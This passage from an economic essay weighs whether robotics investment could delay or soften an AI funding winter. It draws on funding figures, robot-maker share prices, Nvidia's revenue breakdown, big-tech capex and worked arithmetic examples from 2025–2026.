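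Investment is also shifting towards robot software, the part of robotics most like the rest of AI. In China, investors increasingly prefer companies that develop robots' "brains" to companies that build the bodies, because hardware prices are falling, according to 72news.ru. Three such developers, X Square, Galaxea and Spirit AI, are each worth about $3 billion. *AI investment shifts toward humanoid robotics as bubble concerns grow* (Mitra, 2025) attributes investors' interest in humanoids largely to AI. It quotes Daiva Rakauskaitė, a venture investor who expected the AI bubble to burst within two to three years but remained confident about robotics in general, because hardware was getting cheaper and real uses for robots were emerging.

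### Factories, armies and the Chinese state

The best argument for independence concerns customers rather than investors. A car factory that needs welding robots will probably still need them after a chatbot company fails. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc reported record sales of 242 billion yen for the quarter to September 2026, and its orders rose by 49%, according to *Industrieroboter Aktien*, an article on a German investment site. *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 industrial robots in 2029, a third more than in 2025.

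But these customers have slumps of their own. In 2025, while AI was booming, robot installations fell by 19% in Japan and 11% in Italy. As in the 1980s, their suppliers also have little reason to pay for new AI. Fanuc is working with Fujitsu, Yaskawa and Kawasaki on a platform for robots that learn, which uses Nvidia's technology, but it could drop the project in a downturn and keep selling ordinary robots.

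Military demand for robots is even less likely to depend on opinion about chatbots. The war expanded Ukraine's market for ground robots to about $252 million in 2025, according to an estimate cited by the Minfin columnist. A military robot company paid from defence budgets might keep its sales through an AI winter. But Anduril and Saronic raise capital from venture investors who also own stakes in AI companies. Drones also don't need better language models to follow a target.

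China's government is the largest potential source of independent support. McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* notes that the government has made embodied AI a national priority and set up a $138 billion innovation fund. The fund is meant to last about twenty years, so it averages roughly $7 billion a year, and that money also has to cover AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Even so, the government may keep funding robotics if private investors stop, because it wants robots to look after an ageing population.

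The same government has tried to restrain the boom. In November 2025 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the humanoid industry should "balance the speed against the risks of bubbles", Bloomberg reported. China already had more than 150 humanoid makers, and the agency worried that too many of them were producing similar machines. Tighter control of stock-market listings has since slowed the flow of capital to robot companies, according to 72news.ru. Chinese policy therefore makes robotics somewhat less dependent on sentiment about AI, but it also exposes companies to government decisions that could come at a bad time.

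### The slump of 2022

In the last downturn in technology funding, robotics investment fell about as much as AI investment. It dropped 26% in 2022, from $13.3 billion to $9.9 billion, according to PitchBook, while Stanford's AI Index recorded a 27% fall in private AI investment as a whole. Rising interest rates probably drove both down, so the similar declines do not prove that AI's troubles spread to robotics. This hardly matters for the fourth step, because robotics gave no protection, whatever the cause.

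The decline was deeper in the countries that F-Prime covers. Investment there fell from $18.9 billion in 2021 to $13.0 billion in 2022 and $8.5 billion in 2023, a 55% decline in two years. By the 50% test, Western robotics had a short winter. Investment was still falling in 2023, after ChatGPT had revived interest in AI.

Self-driving vehicles accounted for most of the decline in the first year, when their funding fell from $9.7 billion to $4.1 billion. F-Prime Capital (2023) explained that investors had begun to doubt these companies' path to commercial use. Funding was much steadier for robots with a definite job and known customers than for vehicles, whose future profits were potentially large but uncertain. Funding for robots built for one industry, such as warehouse or surgical robots, rose slightly in 2022, then fell to $6.0 billion in 2023, 13% below its 2021 level.

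This offers little reassurance about companies building humanoids and robot foundation models. They raised only $0.2 billion in 2022, too little to judge from the slump how investors would treat them now. Their funding rounds are very large and their profits are distant, so they look more like the self-driving companies of 2021 than like the makers of surgical robots.

### Robot shares before the AI sell-off

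Robotics shares rose along with the AI boom in 2025. F-Prime calculated an average gain of about 30% for listed robotics companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, and about 50% for Chinese ones. In 2026, according to F-Prime's later figures, shares fell by an average of 21% in the first group and 57% in China, while the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, rose 19%.

Geekplus, a Chinese maker of warehouse robots, increased its revenue by 25% and its new orders by 36% in the first half of 2026, City News Service reports. Its shares still fell 81% between January and November 6, from HK$33.50 to HK$6.40, less than half their IPO price. Dobot, which makes robot arms, unveiled a humanoid in March 2025, and its shares reached HK$83.80. By November 2026 they had fallen 80% to HK$16.70, although Dobot's revenue had doubled in the first half of the year. Its losses also grew, from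 41 million yuan to 108 million, partly because it spent much more on research.

Unitree has been even more volatile. It listed in Shanghai on August 19, 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, according to *Unitree Aktie* (2026). The shares reached 1,100 yuan that day and closed at 845. A week later they were at 591.53 yuan, about 877 times earnings per share, compared with an industry average of 39 times, according to *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026). They fell to about 404 yuan in mid-October and recovered to 657 by November 6. Unitree's robots did not change enough in those eleven weeks to justify such swings.

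New listings may have pushed down the shares of older robotics companies, for reasons that have little to do with language models. When Unitree went public, UBTech's shares fell more than 10% in a day, and *UBTech Aktie* (2026) suggests that investors who wanted a Chinese humanoid company now had a choice. More than a dozen robotics companies have listed in Hong Kong since 2025, and over 30 more are waiting to list.

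This is evidence that robot shares do not simply copy AI shares, but it doesn't mean they would protect AI. To soften an AI winter, robotics funding has to hold up in the years when other AI funding collapses. In 2026 robot shares fell heavily while the rest of AI did well. If robotics can slump for its own reasons at any time, one of those slumps may happen to fall in an AI winter.

The formula from the beginning of the argument shows how much this luck could matter. Suppose robotics made up a fifth of AI investment, and all other AI investment fell by 60%. If robotics held steady, the total would fall by

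0.8 × 60% = 48%,

just short of the threshold for a winter. If robotics happened to fall by 50% that year for unrelated reasons, the total would fall by

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%.

Share prices are only a rough guide to this, because they can move separately from private funding. In 2026, listed robot companies were losing value while private ones were raising record amounts. Private investors may have been more patient or just slower to notice.

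### When AI shares fell

The AI sell-off of autumn 2026 was a more relevant test. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq fell 17.9% between October 6 and November 20 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The evidence from robot shares during those weeks was mixed.

Unitree's shares recovered by more than 60% from mid-October to November 6, a period that included one of the worst days for American AI shares. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, a broad index of American companies, fell 4.4% on November 5 after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Unitree's shares had already fallen more than 60% from their peak, though, so there may have been fewer nervous shareholders left to sell.

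Other robot shares fell when AI shares did. On November 20, when Nvidia lost 14%, Fanuc's American-traded shares fell 5.5% despite its record orders. UBTech had already fallen 13.3% in Hong Kong that day, to its lowest price since January 2025, although its revenue had doubled in the first half of the year. Hong Kong's market closes before New York's opens, so UBTech's shareholders could not have been reacting to Nvidia's fall that day. The company had announced nothing, and a financial news service blamed pressure on the whole robotics sector. Shareholders may have been reacting to earlier losses or to a wider decline in Chinese shares. A week later, UBTech gained nearly 11% on a day when Hong Kong's technology index rose 6.5%.

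Some apparent links have little to do with robots. ABB's shares dropped nearly 6% on October 20, which CNA's *AI worries weigh on ABB shares despite record orders* attributes to ABB's role as a supplier to data centres. Teradyne, which owns Universal Robots, a leading maker of light robot arms, saw its shares lose about 27% in a month. The fall is weak evidence about robots because Teradyne earns most of its money from machines that test chips.

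Unitree's largest share price moves late in the year owed more to Chinese policy. On November 23 its shares rose by the daily limit of 20%, to 708 yuan. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (2026) attributes the rise to a government plan to encourage robots in nursing homes and new measures to stop a sell-off in Chinese shares. Nvidia's shares also jumped that day, but only after trading in Shanghai had ended. On December 1 shares in Unitree, which earns at least 40% of its revenue abroad, fell 8%. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* attributes the fall to China's announcement of export controls on some legged robots.

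The AI sell-off is also limited evidence about a future winter because of what caused it. Investors mainly worried that technology companies were borrowing and spending too much on data centres, as The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) describes. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that it is too early to tell whether the larger AI bubble is deflating too, according to Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* (2026). Robot companies own few data centres, so this worry should hurt them less than most. They would be much more exposed if investors decided that AI models had stopped improving, because investors value humanoid companies highly on the assumption that better models will make the machines useful.

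Private investors were still funding robot companies in November. The Minfin columnist notes that Agile Robots, which already has industrial customers, and Genesis AI, which is only beginning to expand, each announced a $500 million round that month. Rounds of this size usually take months to negotiate, so both companies may have agreed terms before the worst of the sell-off. Early shareholders in some other companies seem less confident. At the end of October, sellers were offering stakes in private Chinese robot companies at 65 to 80% of the value set in the last funding round. Microintelligence postponed its October listing at short notice, partly because of market conditions. City News Service cautions that one postponement does not mean robot companies can no longer list.

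## Robotics beside total AI spending

Robotics funding fell along with the rest of AI in the downturn of 2022. Even if it held steady in the next downturn, the sector at its present size would delay an AI winter by two or three months at most. It could delay it much longer if it kept growing very fast while the rest of AI shrank, but investors would have to behave quite differently from how they did in 2022.

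### What pays for AI in late 2026

The largest part of AI spending is capital expenditure (capex), here mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Four American companies dominate it: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. Together they spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reports that, after their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year.

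The plans have changed little since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of the companies' forecasts at the end of October at $720 billion to $740 billion, the same range as in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

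Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses, including some of the robots in them. But the total also leaves out Chinese companies, smaller data-centre owners and the salaries of AI researchers. The Tribune reports a separate McKinsey figure, which puts investment in AI infrastructure and models on track for $769 billion in 2026. This is close to the capex total, but probably by coincidence. McKinsey's figure for 2025 was only $145 billion, about a third of the four companies' capex that year, so McKinsey must be measuring something else.

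The companies still fund most of their capex from established businesses such as advertising, cloud computing and online shopping. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four together generated $62 billion more than they spent in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. If lenders and shareholders stopped providing money, these companies would have to stop raising their spending, but they probably wouldn't have to halve it. Income from search advertising therefore protects AI spending against a loss of outside funding much more than income from robots does.

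AI is also bringing in a lot of money. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. It took in as much every four days as all the makers of humanoids did in the first half of the year, by IDC's count. It is also close to breaking even. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of nearly $1 billion in the previous one. The company blamed the loss largely on $5 billion of computing it had to secure through expensive short-term contracts. Some of its revenue may not last, because it comes from developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic is trying to limit.

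OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish because the company is private and most of the figures come from leaks. In September, media reports put its annualised revenue, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, at about $70 billion. The Financial Times then saw documents that put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with other companies.

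OpenAI's annualised revenue has apparently stopped growing. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below the company's target. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and an unnamed source told Forlini that it has $130 billion left. At this year's rate, that would last nearly three years.

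Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, about a sixth of the four companies' capex. The comparison is rough because the two developers may count sales through partners differently, and the four companies earn AI revenue of their own. But it shows that investors in data centres, like investors in robots, are paying mainly for sales they expect later.

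Outside money is becoming more important as the surplus shrinks. Meta is building data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion. It will pay only a fifth of that, and other investors will pay the rest and rent the buildings to Meta. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta also wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX has arranged to lease $40 billion of chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo. SoftBank is selling $11 billion of bonds to help fund its next investment in OpenAI, according to The Tribune. Borrowing costs have risen, and lenders can lose confidence much faster than advertisers do.

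Long contracts make a sudden collapse in AI spending less likely. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, about 18 times a year of robotics funding, and Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing through 2045. These commitments overlap where one company has promised to pay another, and a customer in serious trouble may renegotiate or default. Even so, they could keep money moving into data centres for some time after enthusiasm fades.

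### Nvidia's sales to robot developers

Capex totals don't show what the chips are for, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea.

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The other $8.2 billion came from Edge Computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia defines this category as covering personal computers, game consoles, workstations and equipment for mobile networks as well as robots and cars. The company introduced it in early 2026 and stopped publishing a separate figure for cars. Our World in Data (2026) compared the old and new accounts for eight quarters and confirmed that Edge Computing is the sum of the old lines for games, professional graphics, cars and other devices.

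The last separate figure for automotive sales is therefore almost a year old. In the quarter to January 25, 2026, Nvidia's automotive sales were $604 million and its data-centre sales were $62.3 billion, or $1 from cars for every $103 from data centres, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. Cars supplied about a tenth of the revenue from what Nvidia now calls Edge Computing. If that share has held, cars brought in roughly $850 million in the latest quarter, or 0.7% of the company's revenue.

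This understates how much robot developers spend on AI chips, because they also train their models in data centres. Parameter reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said physical AI brought in $6 billion in the financial year that ended in January. Automotive sales were only $2.35 billion that year, so more than half of the $6 billion must have come from other lines, presumably in large part from data-centre chips. Kress also said that training a robot or a robotaxi takes far more computing than training a chatbot.

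PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that physical AI revenue nearly tripled in the latest quarter. If the earlier $6 billion was spread evenly through the year, at $1.5 billion a quarter, quarterly physical AI revenue is now about $4.5 billion. That would be 4% of Nvidia's revenue, up from just under 3% in the last financial year. This may well overstate robotics revenue, since Nvidia decides what counts as physical AI and has good reason to define it broadly.

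So robot developers' money does reach the companies that supply the rest of AI, which gives some support to the financial half of the argument's third step. But it doesn't necessarily pay for more research. In its last financial year Nvidia returned $41.1 billion to shareholders, while its operating expenses, including all its research and development, were $23.1 billion. In the latest quarter it returned another $28.1 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Nvidia already has more cash than it wants to spend on research, so an extra billion dollars from robot makers would probably go to shareholders too. The extra billion would matter more in a winter, when Nvidia might otherwise have to cut its research, but by then robot makers might be buying fewer chips.

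If all Nvidia's other sales halved, physical AI revenue would have to grow about thirteenfold to replace the lost revenue. If it tripled every year, that would take a little over two years. Rapid growth during a downturn therefore matters far more for robotics than a large market share today. But the one year in which physical AI revenue is known to have tripled was also a boom year for the rest of AI.

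### How long robots could delay a winter

A worked example gives a rough idea of how long robotics could delay a winter. It assumes $725 billion of other AI spending, which is still within the range of the four companies' forecasts, and $50 billion of robotics spending, roughly what F-Prime counted in the first nine months of 2026. The total is $775 billion, so a winter would mean a fall below half of that, or $387.5 billion.

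If robotics stays at $50 billion, other spending can drop to $337.5 billion before the total crosses that line. This is a fall of

(725 − 337.5) / 725 ≈ 53%,

compared with 50% if there were no robotics at all. Now suppose that other AI spending shrinks steadily at 30% a year. It takes about 1.94 years to fall by 50% and 2.14 years to fall by 53%. The difference is between two and three months.

| What happens to robotics spending | How far other AI spending can fall before a winter | Delay at a fall of 30% a year |
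|---|---|---|
| It falls in step with the rest | 50% | None |
| It falls half as far as the rest | 52% | About 1 month |
| It stays at $50 billion | 53% | 2 to 3 months |
| It doubles to $100 billion | 60% | About 8 months |

The $50 billion figure overestimates AI spending on robotics, because much of it will go to other things, such as uncrewed warships, Waymo's cars and depots, and motors and batteries. Nvidia's physical AI revenue is a stricter measure. It is $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year, although this excludes researchers' salaries and chips from other suppliers. If robotics contributed a steady $18 billion a year, it would delay the next AI winter by less than a month.

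The two figures also measure different things. The $725 billion is what four companies plan to spend in one year. The $50 billion is what robotics companies have raised, and a start-up that raised $1 billion in 2026 may still be spending it in 2029. This helps the argument a little, because robot makers could keep working for a while after investors stopped funding them. But some of the robotics money will go on renting data centres that already count as capex, so adding the two figures counts that money twice. The example is too rough to do much more than distinguish months from years.

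If other spending fell by 60%, to $290 billion, robotics would have to contribute about $97.5 billion a year to prevent a winter, nearly twice the generous figure. But if robotics spending doubled every year while other AI spending fell by 30% a year, after two years robotics would reach $200 billion and the rest would be down to $355 billion. The total would then be at its lowest, $555 billion, which is 28% below where it started, so there would be no winter by the 50% test.

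This is the best case for the argument, and it is hard to believe. Investors would have to take more than half their money out of the rest of AI within two years and quadruple what they put into robots. In 2022 they cut both. Even with total spending unchanged, people working on language models would lose half their funding. Robotics would sustain AI progress only if the robot makers spent much of the $200 billion on models, or on data that improved models outside robotics.

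### What would the robots have to earn?

Robotics optimists can reply that investors pay for the market they expect, so present sales are irrelevant. In the most ambitious version of this argument, Jensen Huang says robotics gives the technology industry its first chance at $50 trillion worth of industries that it has hardly been able to enter, HeadTopics reports.

The $50 trillion is the size of those industries, not a forecast of robot sales. Even if robots did all the physical work, their makers would earn only part of that sum, because robots have to cost less than the wages they save and competition pushes prices down further. A better test is how much revenue robots would have to generate, and by when, to justify what investors are paying.

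Suppose that investors put in an amount *I* and want a return of *r* a year for *n* years. At the end of that time the companies are worth *k* times their yearly profit, and profit is a share *m* of revenue. The companies then need yearly revenue of

*I*(1 + *r*)^*n* / (*k* × *m*).

Reasonable values might be a return of 15%, a company value of 20 times profit and a profit margin of 10%. McKinsey's count of investment in general-purpose robotics in 2026 comes to a little over $30 billion a year. For $30 billion invested in 2026 to pay off by 2040, the companies would need revenue of about

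30 × 1.15^14 / (20 × 0.1) ≈ $106 billion

in that year. Each further year of investment adds to the requirement.

McKinsey's forecast of a $370 billion market in 2040 would justify about four years of investment at the present rate. So the hopes behind the robotics boom are not absurd, but they depend on the forecast being right and on the start-ups winning sales that might go to Fanuc or a Chinese state-owned company. The assumed profit margin is also a guess. At 5%, the same forecast would justify less than two years of investment.

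Robotics would need much more investment to rescue AI. Suppose that investors put $100 billion a year into robotics from 2026 to 2028. On the same assumptions, robot companies would need about $930 billion of revenue in 2040, two and a half times McKinsey's forecast. But $930 billion is less than 2% of Huang's $50 trillion. Figures like Huang's are a poor guide to investment because almost any sum looks sensible if robots need to capture only a few per cent of an enormous market. His figure doesn't show whether they will capture 2% or 0.2% of that market by 2040.

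Data centres are a harder test because much of their equipment wears out sooner. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the same split applies to $730 billion of capex, the buildings last 20 years and the owners want a 10% return, they would need about $139 billion a year after running costs to recover what they spent in 2026. If running costs take half of revenue, they would need roughly $280 billion of revenue a year until 2032, not counting anything they build in 2027.

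Robots can supply at most a tiny fraction of this in time. IDC's forecast implies a $15 billion market for humanoids in 2030. If their makers spent a tenth of those sales on AI computing, data-centre owners would receive $1.5 billion, about 0.5 per cent of what they need. Factory robots, robotaxis and drones would add some revenue, though most involve little spending on computing. At the same one-tenth share, robot sales would have to reach about $2.8 trillion a year to cover the full amount.

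Robots don't need to cover the whole bill, because chatbots, coding tools and better-targeted advertising already pay part of it. If those covered three-quarters of it, robots would need sales of about $700 billion a year by around 2030, still nearly twice what McKinsey expects in 2040. By 2040, most of the servers the companies bought in 2026 will have been scrap for eight years. Robots might one day justify building data centres, but revenue from software will have to pay for the current data centres.

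### If capable robots come with automated research

People who expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years think a funding winter is possible but unlikely, so they see little need for robotics to delay one. They also expect AI to automate a large share of office work soon. If both happen, they think revenue will keep growing very fast and investors will have no reason to leave. They expect shortages of energy or chips to slow this growth but not stop it.

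They expect robots to follow from the same progress. An AI system that can do the work of a research laboratory could probably also work out how to build and control machines that reliably run mines, power plants and chip factories. Capable robots would then arrive when AI companies were richer than ever. If research automation fails, robots will probably be late too, so they are least likely to be available during a winter, when AI companies would most need the revenue from them.

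General models have recently become better at controlling robots, which supports this link. Anthropic's results support the optimism about revenue. Its shares are trading 45% above the price it sold them for in November, Forlini reports, so investors will still pay for a fast-growing AI company during a sell-off.

Other evidence fits this view less well. OpenAI's revenue has reportedly been flat for two months, although its leading model is among the most capable in the world. McKinsey found that 89% of organisations regularly use AI but only 37% report any benefit to their profits, which would be surprising if AI were about to take over office work. Waymo's slow expansion shows that a machine can be ready long before it is common. Power plants also need land, permits and a grid connection, which an AI researcher cannot produce through research alone.

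Robotics might also do better than the rest of AI if a winter started for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as a rise in interest rates or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Models and robots might then keep improving while funding was scarce, and robot sales would bring in needed revenue. But higher interest rates would hurt robot start-ups too, as they seem to have done in 2022, and a war over Taiwan would also leave robot makers short of chips.

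Robots would be more useful if AI models stopped improving after they had become good enough for a lot of physical work. Investors would lose interest in training larger models, but engineers could spend years putting the existing ones into machines. Robot sales might then grow during an AI winter, as factory robot sales did in Japan during the second one. This would require many kinds of robots that already worked well without supervision, and the clearest example so far is a taxi service that still loses money.
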